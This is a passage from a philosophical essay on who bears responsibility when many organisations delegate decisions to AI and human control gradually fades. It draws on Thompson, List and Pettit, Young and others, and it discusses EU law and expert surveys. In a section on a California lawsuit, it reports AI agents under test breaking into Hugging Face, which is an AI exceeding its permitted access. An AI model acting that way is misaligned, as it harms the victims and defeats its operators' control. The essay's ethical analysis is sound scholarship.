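The third person is an official at the regulator, whose minister orders him to approve the sale. Dobel describes a traditional view, which John Burke defended in 1986, that officials should carry out democratic decisions and ask for clearer instructions when unsure. Dobel thinks this view produces timid officials, but it has some merit. Nobody elected the official, and if he blocked everything that privately worried him, he would take power from people whom voters did elect. An order from an elected minister therefore seems a better excuse than an order from a sales manager.

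However, the minister's order excuses only what the minister ordered. If the minister told the official to approve the sale, and the official also stopped counting how many organisations had delegated, he can't blame the minister for the missing count. His excuse would be even weaker if the minister had relied on his assurance that the sale was safe.

### Describing the outcome more narrowly

Thompson advises us to be as careful in defining the outcome as in deciding whether a person is to blame for it. We may find that no individual caused the environmental harm from the Gulf oil spill, but we have a better chance of finding someone who failed to take the usual safety precautions in drilling the well.

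"Humanity lost control" is at least as broad as the environmental harm from the spill. Suppose investigators in the delegation case break down the loss of control and find the failures below.

| Narrower failure | Who might answer for it | What they could have done |
|---|---|---|
| The developer sold the system widely without studying what would happen if most organisations used it | The executive who approved the sales plan | Paid for a study before expanding sales |
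| A company dismissed everyone who knew how to do the work | Its director and board | Kept a small team in practice |
| The regulator reviewed each sale separately and never counted them | The head of the regulator | Required every buyer to report |
| The legislature never voted on a bill to limit delegation | The committee chair who kept it off the agenda | Scheduled a vote |
| Customers moved to organisations that had delegated because they were faster | Nobody in particular | Little, acting alone |

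Particular people are responsible for the first four failures, at least if they had no good excuse. No one is responsible for the fifth, because each customer bought a legal service and took every precaution anyone expected of them. Nor is anyone obviously responsible for some other parts of the story, such as the way everyone's business came to depend on the system's speed. Braham and van Hees would describe the result as fragmented responsibility, since the executive and the committee chair are responsible for different features of the same loss.

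For Thompson, a narrower description can cover a pattern of decisions or an organisation's continuing practice as well as a single act, which is important when the harm is gradual. A hospital might renew its contract for the system every January for eight years without ever checking whether the staff could still take over. Even if no single renewal looks like a mistake, the practice does, and the directors who kept it up can be held responsible for it.

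This advice is hard to carry over from oil to AI. Thompson's example refers to the usual precautions, which an experienced drilling engineer knows. Nobody knows the usual precautions against handing over too many of a society's decisions to AI, because no society has been in that position before. With hindsight, anyone can think of a study that the developer should have paid for, but to blame the executive, we would have to show that it was reasonable to expect the study at the time. This would be much easier if a regulator or an industry body had already written the precaution down, which is one reason to start writing such rules before anyone knows where the threshold is.

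### Small faults and visible people

Many people will find the table unsatisfying, because a missing study and a bill that never reached a vote seem small compared with the harm, just as the ninety reprimands did. Thompson largely accepts this, writing that even after we have blamed everyone as far as we fairly can, "the enormity of the outcome exceeds even the collective sum" of what individuals did. But he argues that people are still responsible for their specific mistakes, however small these look beside the disaster. For the future, he proposes giving named people design responsibility, a duty to oversee and correct how an organisation is built.

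Thompson may concede too much here. Blame need not add up to the damage, and a fault can be serious even if avoiding it would have taken little effort. Suppose the developer's executive cancels a two-week study after reading a memo that puts the chance of an irreversible loss of control at one in ten. He saves only two weeks, but he knowingly takes an enormous risk with other people's future. Braham and van Hees likewise call it "too quick" to conclude in principle that individual responsibility falls short, and trace such conclusions mainly to a problem of method. Still, if there was no memo and nobody had reason to suspect the danger, the individual faults would be small, and bad conduct would not explain most of the harm.

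Another worry is that a search for specific mistakes will mostly find people who left a trace. An investigator can find the manager who signed the contract much more easily than the investor who mentioned over dinner that he would sell his shares unless the company cut its staff. The people who made a decision may also have left. Bovens points out that committee members contribute rules and often leave before anyone can put them into practice, so an organisation's conduct often results from "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". The person in the job when things go wrong may have had little to do with those traditions or decisions.

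Thompson's criteria do not assign people more responsibility just because their part is more visible. Omissions count as causes, so a senior manager who never asked a question can be responsible. Thompson says that people who directly cause a disaster are no more culpable than some of those above them, and sometimes less. An executive can also be responsible without having foreseen the particular lapse. If a company pays its staff to finish as fast as possible, any competent executive should expect that someone will neglect safety. Dobel adds that, in Thompson's view, people who help set up a routine remain responsible for it, as Beame did after he changed jobs.

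These are good reasons not to put all the blame on whoever signed the contract, but they don't help an investigator find the others who share it. If human influence faded over twenty years, many of the people who designed the routines would have retired or died, and some of the decisive conversations would have left no record.

The philosopher Marion Smiley has criticised Thompson's criteria themselves. In *From Moral Agency to Collective Wrongs*, she agrees that groups can't act and intend in the way the prevailing notion of moral responsibility requires. But she argues that only one notion of responsibility, a "distinctly Kantian" one, has this requirement, and she sketches another that could apply to groups. If she is right, Thompson's criteria may be less neutral than he supposes, and a group could be responsible for harm that can't be explained by any member's fault.

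The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* reports that some people ask how we can hope to prevent very serious harms that really are the product of many hands if we don't hold groups responsible for them. Thompson could answer that we should fine the organisations as well as ask what their directors did. That would cover the ninety organisations and the developer, but not their millions of customers, who have no shared funds to pay a fine and no director to question.

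## The view that companies, states or AI systems are responsible

A government can fine a company without thinking that the company deserves blame, just as it can tax one. Some philosophers hold that a company can itself deserve blame, in addition to the people who run it. If they are right, organisations would be to blame for some of the harm that no individual seems to be to blame for.

### When an organisation can be to blame

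Christian List and Philip Pettit make the best-known case for this view in their book *Group Agency* (2011). They start from a modest idea of an agent as something that has aims, keeps track of its surroundings and acts accordingly. Their example is a small robot that looks for cylinders lying on their sides and sets them upright. A company easily counts as an agent in this sense, because it has a strategy, keeps accounts and employs people to carry out its plans. Its positions can also differ from those of its members, as in Pettit's committee.

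Blame requires more than agency, since nobody would blame the robot for leaving a cylinder on its side. List and Pettit argue that an agent is fit to be held responsible if it faces a choice between better and worse options, can understand and judge those options, and has enough control to choose between them.

Organisations constantly face choices that matter morally, such as whether to test a drug for another year. An organisation can also judge its options if its members can raise moral questions and it has a procedure for answering them. A company whose board discusses only profit can still be blamed, because the board could discuss safety.

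Control is the hardest condition to establish, because everything a company does is done by some person, who already seems to control it. List and Pettit answer with an analogy. Someone heats water in a sealed flask until a molecule breaks the glass. If that molecule had missed, another would have broken the glass, because the water was boiling. Similarly, a particular saleswoman signs the contract with a hospital, but if she had been ill that day, a colleague would have signed it, because the company had set sales targets and approved the product. The company therefore controls whether somebody signs, but the saleswoman can't use its responsibility as an excuse, because she still controls whether she signs herself.

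The AI developer in the delegation case meets all these conditions. It chose between selling the system widely and first studying what would happen if most organisations used it. It employed people who could raise the question, even if a manager ignored them, and it could have capped its sales. It couldn't control whether a rival would sell a similar system, which might reduce its responsibility for the final loss of control, but hardly for selling without a study.

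A ministry is a less clear case. Its officials can gather and weigh evidence, but a minister sets its priorities and the law limits its powers. If the regulator's statute only allowed it to review each sale separately, it lacked control over the total, and we should ask about the state as a whole, whose legislature could have changed the statute. A state seems organised enough to answer for what it failed to do ten years ago, since it signs treaties and repays money that earlier governments borrowed, even though its branches often work against each other. This matters if human influence fades over decades, because a state outlasts its officials.

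An industry fails a more basic test of responsibility, because it isn't an agent. AI developers compete and have no common procedure for deciding how many systems to sell. A trade association can make collective decisions, but only about its own activities, such as lobbying. People who blame "the AI industry" may mean that most of its companies are to blame, or that the companies ought to have organised themselves. The second claim raises the separate question of what duties unorganised groups have.

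List and Pettit suggest that it can make sense to hold a group responsible before it fully qualifies as responsible. Parents do something similar when they trust a teenager with more than she has earned, hoping that she will grow into it. A government could likewise blame an industry to push its companies into creating a joint safety body. This could be good policy, but it doesn't show that the industry deserved the blame.

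Delegation to AI could also make organisations less fit to bear responsibility. A bank that has dismissed everyone who understood its lending may no longer be able to judge or control what it lends. As with the director who dismissed the purchasing department, this wouldn't excuse the bank if it could have foreseen the danger when it delegated. Investigators should therefore look mainly at what the ninety organisations could judge and control on the day they signed, rather than when human control was lost.

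### Who pays when an organisation is punished

Thompson objects that a penalty on an organisation still falls on people. A court can't imprison a hospital chain. If it fines the chain 50 million dollars, the chain may close a ward and dismiss nurses who had argued against delegation, after the executive who pushed it through has left with a bonus. If a court fines a ministry, taxpayers pay.

One reply is that punishing a person also hurts people who did nothing wrong. A father's prison sentence harms his children, but he is still guilty. Shareholders also have less reason to complain than nurses do, since they would have received the profits from delegation and accepted the risk of losses when they bought their shares.

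This reply works better for companies than for ministries, and does little for the nurses. Courts and regulators could spare the nurses by using penalties other than fines, such as making the hospital chain retrain staff to do the work without AI, appointing an outside monitor, or forbidding the chain to delegate more work to AI.

List and Pettit add that if we never held organisations responsible, people would have a reason to set up organisations that could do harm without anyone answering for it. They would hold both the organisation and the members who played their parts responsible, which is compatible with most of what Thompson says. The remaining dispute is whether an organisation can deserve blame that we could not divide among its members.

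### Whether an AI system could answer for harm

If a company can be a responsible agent without a body or feelings, perhaps an AI system can be one too. List draws this parallel in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), tentatively arguing that AI systems could in principle meet the conditions that he and Pettit set for groups, and might then hold limited rights and legal personhood, as companies do. In his view, AI systems wouldn't need to be conscious for this, though consciousness would bear on whether they have a stronger moral status.

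List also recommends that regulators allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if engineers have built them to function as moral agents, or if some arrangement transfers liability to somebody who can pay. The second option seems more useful for now, because developers can already buy insurance, while people will probably disagree for a long time about whether a system that reasons fluently about right and wrong has the capacity to judge.

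Leibo and colleagues (2025) try to avoid that disagreement in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* by treating personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can grant separately and for practical reasons. For example, an AI agent might be able to make contracts and suffer penalties for breaking them without having a right to vote. Maritime law offers a partial precedent. When a shipowner is out of reach, a claimant can sometimes bring a case against the ship itself, and the court can seize it. A similar rule might help someone who lost money to an AI agent that is still trading online after its owner disappeared.

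The main worry about treating AI systems as responsible is that people would escape responsibility. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a status of "electronic person" for the most sophisticated robots, and more than 150 experts objected in an open letter the next year. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson and the legal scholars Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant argued around the same time that such a status could shield people from liability. Suppose a developer registers its hiring system as a legal person and gives it an account with 100,000 dollars in it. If the system wrongly rejects 20,000 applicants and they all sue it, they can recover at most five dollars each on average. The developer keeps its profits, and its managers don't have to explain the rejections.

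A legislature could prevent this by requiring a large fund or insurance policy and keeping the developer liable for anything beyond it. But then people would pay much as they would if the AI system were not a legal person, and its personhood would matter mostly where nobody could find the owner.

Legal personhood for AI would help even less with gradual disempowerment. Suing the system would leave out the directors whose decisions would cause the loss even if the software worked perfectly. Giving AI systems their own money and the power to make contracts could also speed up disempowerment, because some spending would no longer depend on any human's wishes. This is a good reason not to adopt AI personhood merely to simplify lawsuits, though it isn't a decisive objection to every form of it.

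### Which organisations experts expect to act

Even if many organisations can bear responsibility, some have more reason to act than others. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 specialists in AI risk from 37 countries who should deal with 24 risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and can then change their answers. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

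The experts rated seven kinds of actor from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible). The study's website, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, defines each kind. General-purpose developers create the large models that other products are built on, and specialised developers build systems for a particular industry. Deployers use AI in their own operations or products, as the ninety organisations did. Infrastructure providers supply computing power or data. Governance actors make or enforce laws and standards. The other two are users and "affected stakeholders", people whom AI decisions affect indirectly.

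Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility as a mixture of obligation (how far an actor should lead efforts against the risk), capability (whether it has the skills and resources to do so) and causal influence (how much it contributes to the harm). This definition is closest to forward-looking responsibility, and a high score doesn't mean that an actor is blameworthy. Experts gave a single score for all three, so we can't tell whether a government scored 5 because it could do a great deal or because it had made things worse.

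General-purpose developers received median ratings of 4 or 5 for nearly all the risks, and governance actors did for most of them. Affected stakeholders received 2 or 3. One expert explained that these stakeholders "lack both the agency and systemic leverage to mitigate risk". The study describes the responsibility of infrastructure providers as comparatively low in one place and as moderate to high for many risks in another. Both descriptions fit because the providers' ratings vary widely by risk. A later study of companies by the same team reports that their mean rating was 4.8 for environmental harm and 2.4 for discrimination.

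Two of the 24 risks are especially close to gradual disempowerment. "Loss of human agency" includes people delegating key decisions to AI in ways that reduce human control, which is almost exactly the delegation case. Deployers received a mean rating of 4.2 for this risk, and infrastructure providers 2.8. "Competitive dynamics" refers to companies or states racing to develop and use AI, at the risk of releasing unsafe systems. The means were 3.8 for deployers and 3.1 for infrastructure providers. Although the study emphasises developers and governments, its experts also expected a lot from deployers such as hospitals and banks, particularly when the risk is that people delegate too many decisions.

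On average, the experts estimated a 16.6% chance that competitive dynamics would cause catastrophic harm by 2030 if governments and companies took no further measures against AI risks, and a 7% chance if they took pragmatic ones. Catastrophic harm could mean more than a million deaths, more than 100 billion dollars in losses, or something less tangible on a similar scale, such as a global collapse of democracy. These estimates provide little evidence about the delegation case, where much of the pressure comes from ordinary business rivalry, as when one hospital delegates because another did.

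The experts disagreed widely in their written comments. One compared AI developers to makers of solar panels, who aren't responsible for what happens to coal miners. On this view, when a call centre replaces its staff with a chatbot, the call centre should look after them, not the chatbot's maker. Another raised the developers' rating for loss of human agency to the maximum, because developers' design choices affect how much autonomy everyone else keeps. A third treated users as primarily responsible for the same risk, because they decide what to delegate.

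Another expert objected to giving governments a high score. Judges are responsible for holding criminals to account but not for the crimes, and the expert thought regulators were in the same position. The analogy helps in assigning blame for a scam, but it seems less helpful for gradual disempowerment, because there may be no single company doing anything wrong that a regulator could punish. If the danger lies in the combined effect of many companies, a government's duty would be to monitor and limit that effect.

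Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that disagreements about responsibility are largely about values, so more data would not settle them. Their experts volunteered or were invited, mostly worked in universities and other research organisations, and were overwhelmingly from North America and Europe. Only nine reported working for a frontier AI company. The ratings are therefore good evidence of what specialists expect, but weaker evidence of who has a duty.

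Like Thompson, the study warns that responsibility shared by many actors can become "responsibility held by none". Competition gives developers a reason to be less careful and to lobby for weaker rules, so the two groups from which the experts expected most could fail together.

### What large companies acknowledge

An organisation is unlikely to act on a risk that it has never considered. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that large companies had considered the same 24 risks. They selected the world's 100 largest listed companies and a random 100 from the next 900, and collected 539 public documents, including an annual report from every company. A language model picked out passages in which a company recognised that an AI risk existed or was relevant, and human reviewers checked the result for every company and risk.

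Among the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged no AI risk, compared with an estimated 62% of the 1,000 largest. Of the top 100, 41 acknowledged discrimination as a risk, but only four acknowledged loss of human agency, all of them in the information sector, which includes software and telecommunications. None acknowledged competitive dynamics or the concentration of power.

The team then compared these results with the ratings from the Delphi study. Deployers made up 96 of the top 100. The table shows some of their results.

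| Risk | Deployers' mean responsibility, out of 5 | Share of the 96 deployers that acknowledged it |
|---|---|---|
| Harm from many AI systems interacting | 4.7 | 1% |
| Discrimination | 4.3 | 43% |
| Loss of human agency | 4.2 | 4% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.8 | 0% |
| Concentration of power | 3.7 | 0% |

Saeri and colleagues found no apparent relationship between how responsible experts thought a company was for a risk and whether the company acknowledged it. This is slightly weaker evidence against the companies than it seems, because deployers' mean ratings for all the risks were between 3.7 and 4.7, and we would not expect such small differences to have much effect on what they acknowledge. It is stronger evidence that about ten times as many deployers mentioned discrimination as loss of human agency, although experts gave them almost the same responsibility for both.

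Companies have obvious reasons to mention discrimination, since a rejected applicant can sue them for it, but nobody can easily sue a bank for its small contribution to a society in which people make fewer decisions. Earlier research on corporate reporting, cited in the study, also found that companies tend to disclose risks to their own finances and neglect risks to everyone else.

A board may have discussed its company's dependence on AI at length without publishing anything, and a company that publishes a paragraph about human control may do nothing to protect that control. The sample also leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, which were not listed companies when the team drew it. Still, a company's silence doesn't excuse it. List and Pettit ask whether an organisation *could* judge its options, and a company with lawyers, risk officers and an annual report of several hundred pages could have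 asked whether it was handing over too much to AI.

One proposal is for all large companies to report on a common set of AI risks, and on further risks that depend on their sector and role. There is some evidence that such rules can change behaviour. When the United Kingdom made listed companies report their greenhouse gas emissions, those companies cut them by about 8% relative to comparable European ones. However, emissions are easier to measure than lost human influence. A useful report on delegation might have to list the decisions a company has handed to AI and give the number of staff who could still make them.

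### How European law divides the duties

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 gives different duties to organisations along the supply chain. If the Act classes an AI system as high-risk, the provider, usually the developer, must manage its risks, test and document it, and design it so that people can oversee it. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to competent people and monitor the system. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a serious risk, it must stop using it and inform the provider and the authorities. A deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system, or puts its own name on one, takes over the provider's duties.

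This makes it harder for an AI provider and the organization using its system to blame each other. If a hospital's hiring system turns out to discriminate, an investigator can ask the provider for its tests and the hospital for the name of the person assigned to oversee the system. Most of this is still in the future, though, because the EU has deferred the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 or later, as Saeri and colleagues note.

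The Act also covers only some of the decisions that the organisations in the delegation case handed over. It lists hiring as a high-risk use, but generally not choosing suppliers or deciding where to invest. Its oversight duties apply to each system in each organisation separately, so all ninety organisations could have a well-trained person overseeing their system and together still pass the threshold of 60.

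Under the EU's AI Act, providers of the most capable general-purpose models have the closest thing to a duty to consider the total effect of delegation to AI. They must assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include harm to society as a whole, and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. A developer could reasonably read this as a reason to study mass delegation. But dependence that grows slowly produces no obvious incident to report, and the Act doesn't specifically require anyone to count how many organisations have delegated their main decisions.

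The revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026, makes manufacturers liable for certain kinds of damage from defective products, whether or not they were at fault. It expressly includes software and AI systems. If several businesses are liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim full compensation from any one of them, and the businesses can then dispute their shares among themselves. The victim of a faulty medical system therefore doesn't have to solve the problem of many hands before being compensated.

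People who had lost influence over their institutions would get little from this directive. It covers death, injury, damage to property and lost data, and a citizen whose vote matters less has suffered none of these. The system might not be defective, and even if it were, its manufacturer could often avoid liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, which might well be true of a hidden threshold. European law therefore barely addresses who pays when ninety useful systems together leave people with less control, although it deals fairly well with injuries caused by an AI system.

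### California's claim against OpenAI

A company can be sued over something that none of its staff ordered. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to "California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards" (Los Angeles Times, November 2026).

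This claim concerns the safeguards that the company controlled around its own tests. It doesn't require that any employee wanted the attack or that an AI system deserves punishment. By calling the attack foreseeable, California in effect denies that the agents' behaviour left a machine responsibility gap, even if no human chose that behaviour. Whether California is right is for the court to decide.

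A similar claim over gradual disempowerment would be much harder to bring. California can name one company and one break-in. In the delegation case, a state would have to sue either a developer whose product worked or ninety organisations that each bought it legally, and would struggle to say when the harm occurred. It would also have to show that the defendants could have foreseen the danger, although nobody knew where the threshold was.

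## The view that everyone involved shares a duty to act, whether or not anyone is to blame

If a state sued over gradual disempowerment, the possible defendants would mostly have obeyed the law. The political theorist Iris Marion Young thought that many serious harms result from lawful, ordinary conduct. In her view, the people whose conduct contributes to such a harm share a duty to change what is happening, even if none of them is to blame.

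### Harm without a wrongdoer

In *Political Responsibility and Structural Injustice*, Young (2003) describes Sandy, a fictional single mother of two. A developer buys her apartment building to turn it into condominiums, so she has to move. She can't afford the few apartments near the suburban mall where she works, and the wait for a housing subsidy is about two years. She finds a one-bedroom apartment a forty-five-minute drive from work and spends her savings on the down payment for a car. Then she learns that she needs three months' rent as a deposit, which she doesn't have, and she may become homeless.

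It is hard to say who wronged Sandy. Her old landlord had the right to sell, and the new one asks for a deposit that is typical in the city. Affluent people who want to live downtown create demand for condominiums, but none of them made her landlord sell. Young calls this a structural injustice. She means that many people, mostly pursuing their own goals within accepted rules, together put a large group under threat of domination or deprivation while others gain power or wealth.

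Young thinks the usual way of assigning responsibility, which she calls the liability model, can't deal with such cases. The model covers blame as well as compensation. To use it, we must connect a particular person's voluntary, informed action to a harm, and nobody can trace Sandy's trouble to one condominium buyer. Under this model, we also treat normal conditions as acceptable and look for someone who departed from them, when those conditions may be the problem. And when we find one person guilty, we tend to assume that everyone else is innocent.

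The main example in *Responsibility and Global Justice* (Young, 2005) is the clothing industry. The retailer J.C. Penney alone had contracts with more than 2,000 suppliers in over 80 countries. A factory owner who pays too little can say that he is barely solvent and that the exporter will go elsewhere if he raises his prices. Some governments of poor countries can say much the same about foreign investors. Young still wants courts to punish owners who break labour law and thugs who beat workers. But she expects two more factories to open elsewhere for each one that shuts down, because the pressure that produced the first one remains.

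Young therefore adds a second model, the social connection model. Everyone whose actions contribute to an unjust process, including its victims, shares responsibility for changing it, and they can do so only by acting together. Garment workers, for example, know the factories better than anyone, and some researchers have found that monitoring schemes set up by employers without them often fail or even do harm. Young also has a practical reason for playing down blame. People who feel accused tend to defend themselves or blame someone else, which is easy here because others are also involved.

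Barry and Ferracioli, in *Young on Responsibility and Structural Injustice*, doubt both parts of this. They think the campaign against sweatshops succeeded partly because it blamed companies such as Nike, whose shoes the campaign's own supporters wore. They also think Young gives up too early on finding someone to blame for Sandy's situation, since politicians had decided how much to spend on social housing. In the delegation case, the legislature could have restricted delegation and didn't, so it seems fair to suspect that someone is to blame there too. Young's model is better as an addition to the search for individual fault than as a reason to skip it.

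Whether a loss of control to AI would be an injustice in Young's sense depends on how it turned out. It clearly would be if the AI developer's owners became immensely rich and everyone else came to depend on them. The case is less clear if executives lost influence along with everyone else and all of them lived comfortably. Even then, people would live under decisions they could no longer contest, which looks a lot like domination, though perhaps not by any human.

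### Who should do more

One objection to Young's view is that it makes nearly everyone responsible for nearly everything. Most people buy clothes, rent or own a home, and use AI, and nobody has time to reform all three industries. Young replies that people have discretion over how they act on a shared responsibility. She therefore avoids the word "duty", which she reserves for specific required actions, but she is describing a forward-looking responsibility in Goodin's sense. She also thinks some people should do more than others. In her 2003 lecture, she said people should consider their connection to the injustice, their power, their privilege and their interest in change. Risse (2011), in his review of her posthumous book *Responsibility for Justice*, reports that she later listed "collective ability" alongside power, privilege and interest.

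Power here means influence over the process that does the harm. Someone who can't respond to every injustice should concentrate on those they have the most power to change. In the delegation case, the legislature could limit delegation by law and the developer could stop selling, so both should do more than any single customer. The AI specialists in the Delphi study likewise expected the most from developers and governments.

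Young thinks privileged people, who have benefited from the process, owe more because they can adapt to change without serious hardship. They need not be powerful. A retired teacher whose pension fund has profited from delegation to AI can't stop it, but she can afford slightly lower returns if the companies in the fund keep enough human staff practiced at the work.

Young uses "interest" to mean what people stand to gain or lose. Staff whom the ninety organisations dismissed have an obvious interest in taking decisions back, and they know which parts of the work are hardest to relearn. The developer has the most to lose from such a change. Young expects the powerful to be reluctant to make changes that would hurt them, and concludes that people with less power have to put pressure on them.

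Collective ability is the capacity to mobilise with others, which is much greater where people already have an organisation. Doctors have professional associations that could tell every hospital to keep some staff able to diagnose without the system. The ten organisations that refused to delegate could also do a lot, because they have working human departments and a commercial reason to want limits on their rivals. They are not to blame, but Young could still ask them to lead because they take part in the same markets.

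Young doesn't say how to weigh these considerations, so they can't settle whether a rich investor should do more than a well-connected union official. They are more useful for identifying what each person could do. For example, the dismissed clerk can explain what people are losing, and the legislator can act on it.

The considerations also have the awkward consequence that being careful can increase an organization's responsibility. Suppose one bank dismisses everyone who understands its lending while another keeps a team in practice. Ten years later, only the second bank can help retrain the industry. If responsibility goes with ability, the second bank should now do more. Barry and Ferracioli make this objection with the example of a country that can't improve working conditions because it wasted money on its military. They add that people have little reason to act now if they know that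 nobody will hold past failures against them. Martha Nussbaum, who wrote the foreword to Young's book, similarly objected that someone who ignores such a responsibility becomes guilty of ignoring it.

Nussbaum seems right that neglecting a duty can make a person or an organisation blameworthy. Young could reply that the careless bank owes more on grounds of privilege, because it saved on salaries, but this fails if the bank has since lost the money. Barry and Ferracioli think that accepting Nussbaum's point would bring Young much closer to the liability model she wanted to supplement, but this seems a minor drawback. A harder problem is that if people may choose how to fulfil a duty, it is often unclear when they have failed. A director who did nothing for ten years has clearly failed, but it is hard to say whether one who attended two conferences on AI safety has.

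### Answering for AI together

Buddeberg (2026), in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, extends Young's model to AI and combines it with the work of the German philosopher Karl-Otto Apel. Apel argued that because people can ask one another for reasons, they share responsibility for discovering problems, discussing them, and making sure someone is assigned to solve them. This "co-responsibility" comes before anyone's particular job, because people first have to notice that a job needs doing.

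Something similar went wrong in the delegation case. The regulator reviewed each sale and the directors looked after their own organisations, but nobody had the job of counting how many organisations had delegated. On Apel's view, they all shared a responsibility to get that job assigned, even though it wasn't theirs to do. Buddeberg mentions the EU's AI Office as the kind of institution people can set up for such work.

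Most of Buddeberg's examples concern injustice in how companies make and use AI. She draws on *Feeding the Machine*, a 2024 book by James Muldoon, Mark Graham and Callum Cant, which describes people in East Africa and South-East Asia who label data for training AI. Like Young's garment workers, they work very long hours on short contracts, for pay at or below subsistence level. But AI is harder to avoid than cheap clothing, since a patient, for example, can't easily refuse the software her hospital uses.

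Buddeberg's article covers loss of control more briefly. She asks whether doctors who rely on AI diagnoses will still be able to judge for themselves. She wants people to debate which systems nobody should build, among them AI that has rights and bears responsibility. She also thinks the shared responsibility includes slowing AI development through law, "so that we do not lose control over it".

Buddeberg's proposal depends heavily on public debate, and AI could damage that too. She writes that a few companies increasingly control public discourse through platforms that run on AI, and wonders in a footnote whether communication will still be a good way to identify problems with AI. If Kulveit and colleagues are right that people could lose influence over culture as well, people have to act early on a duty to debate these things. Buddeberg answers the worry that such efforts will probably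 fail by saying that the duty to fight injustice doesn't depend mainly on the chance of success. This is convincing for speaking up, which often requires little sacrifice, but less so for someone who would lose her job.

### The duty to organise

Even if public debate convinced all hundred organisations that they should limit delegation together, they would still have no procedure for deciding how. Some philosophers object that such a group can't have duties, because nobody can have a duty to do what they can't do, and a group can't act without a way to make decisions.

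In *Can a Random Collection of Individuals Be Morally Responsible?* (1970), Virginia Held imagines strangers in a subway car who watch one passenger attack another. Together they could stop the attacker without much danger, but they all stay in their seats. Held argues that if any reasonable person could see what to do, we can hold the passengers responsible as a group for not doing it. If the right action isn't obvious, as when strangers disagree about how to free a man from a collapsed building, she thinks we can hold them responsible for failing to form a group that could decide.

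Schmid, writing about Held's example, argues that strangers can be fitting targets of collective blame if they have practical knowledge of what they should be doing together, and that this knowledge matters more than whether they are organised. Knudsen (2025), in *Groups and Second-Person Competence*, argues instead that a group with no decision procedure can be answerable to someone if its members can jointly sympathise with that person, act on their sympathy, and feel something like guilt when they fail.

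Five subway passengers might meet both conditions, but the world's AI users seem to meet neither, since they have no victim in front of them and don't know what they should do together. Held's collapsed building is therefore the better comparison for gradual disempowerment.

Van de Poel, Royakkers and Zwart distinguish three kinds of collective in their 2015 book, which helps to show where a duty to organise makes sense. The first is an organised group, such as a hospital, which already has a way to make decisions. The second is a group of people who act together towards a shared aim without a formal structure, as the ten refusing organisations would if they began to campaign together. The third is a set of people with no common aim whom we could still reasonably expect to organise themselves. A hundred directors fit this third kind because they could all meet in one room, but several million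 citizens fit it badly, at least if they have to start from nothing.

Stephanie Collins, in *Group Duties* (2019), accepts that a group without a decision procedure can't have duties, but argues that the individuals in it can have duties to take steps towards organised action. Suppose a swimmer is drowning and it takes four people to launch the rescue boat. Each person on the beach ought to look around for others, say that she is willing to help, and respond to what they do. If they agree on a plan, each has a part in it. If nobody answers, she can't launch the boat, but she can still call the coastguard.

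Collins's account gives us most of what Held wanted without assigning a duty to a group that can't yet make decisions. It is also easier to act on. A director may agree that "the industry" should organise and still do nothing, but if the duty is the director's own, as Collins proposes, he or she ought to call the other directors.

Each director has the full duty, not a hundredth of it. Held later wrote that the responsibility of a random gathering is "distributed among the group members". Radenovic (2024) calls this wording careless, and objects that people who calmly watch a drowning don't divide the responsibility among them. If they did, a bystander could reduce her share by inviting more people to watch.

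Even so, a duty that falls on everyone may lead no one to act, as Thompson feared, because each person can wait for another to start. Schulz (2023), in *So What's My Part?*, explains part of the difficulty. If the guests at a party jointly have a claim to a whole cake, none of them yet knows how big a slice to take. Similarly, a student climate society may have a duty to organise a protest, but this doesn't settle who gets the permit and who paints the banner. The members need a way to divide the work, and they can disagree about which way is fair. Until somebody proposes one, they can all sincerely accept the duty and do nothing.

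Young's considerations could at least help decide who should make the first proposal. In the delegation case, that might be the largest hospital association, because it already has staff, members and a contact list. Its proposal need not be the fairest possible, since the others can argue about it when they meet.

Schulz also answers the objection that one person's refusal would change nothing. Some individual duties exist only because of a collective one. A member of the climate society may have to ask the authorities for a permit for a protest, although her mother has no such duty and the permit would be useless without the protest. Similarly, someone might have a duty to refuse to delegate as part of a joint plan, even if refusing alone might achieve nothing.

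### Taking on what one does not yet control

People sometimes commit themselves to a result that they can't yet bring about. In an example from van de Poel and Sand, a woman worries about traffic safety in her neighbourhood. She has no power to install traffic lights or lower the speed limit, and it would be unreasonable to tell her that safe streets are her responsibility. But if the city does nothing, she may decide to take on that responsibility anyway, and organise her neighbours or run for the city council. We usually hold people responsible for what they already control, but here the woman's commitment comes first and leads her to gain control.

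Van de Poel and Sand think that a person can reasonably commit to achieving a result if she has grounds to believe that a workable way to achieve it exists and that she can gain enough control to supervise it. They compare such a commitment to a promise. Making one is usually admirable but not required, and other people can't impose it on her. A diplomat whose government tells him to solve the Middle East conflict has an official task, but it becomes his moral responsibility only if he accepts it.

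However, taking on a responsibility can be required if the problem is serious and urgent, if the person has or can acquire rare abilities to deal with it, or if she is closely connected to it. She might be partly to blame for it or have authority over that area of policy. Van de Poel and Sand doubt that having helped to cause a problem is enough by itself, though they think it counts for something. Young requires a weaker connection, but the responsibility she assigns is also less demanding. It seems plausible that anyone who contributes to a harmful process should do *something* about it, and that only a stronger connection can oblige them to deal with the whole problem.

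Some responsibilities are better not taken on. The woman who wins a council seat acquires many other duties, and may neglect ones she already had. Van de Poel and Sand also discuss geoengineering, in which people would try to gain control over the climate and might create new risks that they can't control. The developer would create a similar danger if it tried to protect human control by watching all hundred organisations and overriding any decision it considered risky. It could gain the control it needed only by taking it from everyone else. A company that wants to protect people's influence would do better to give its sales figures to a public body and let that body decide.

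### A citizen, an engineer and a minister

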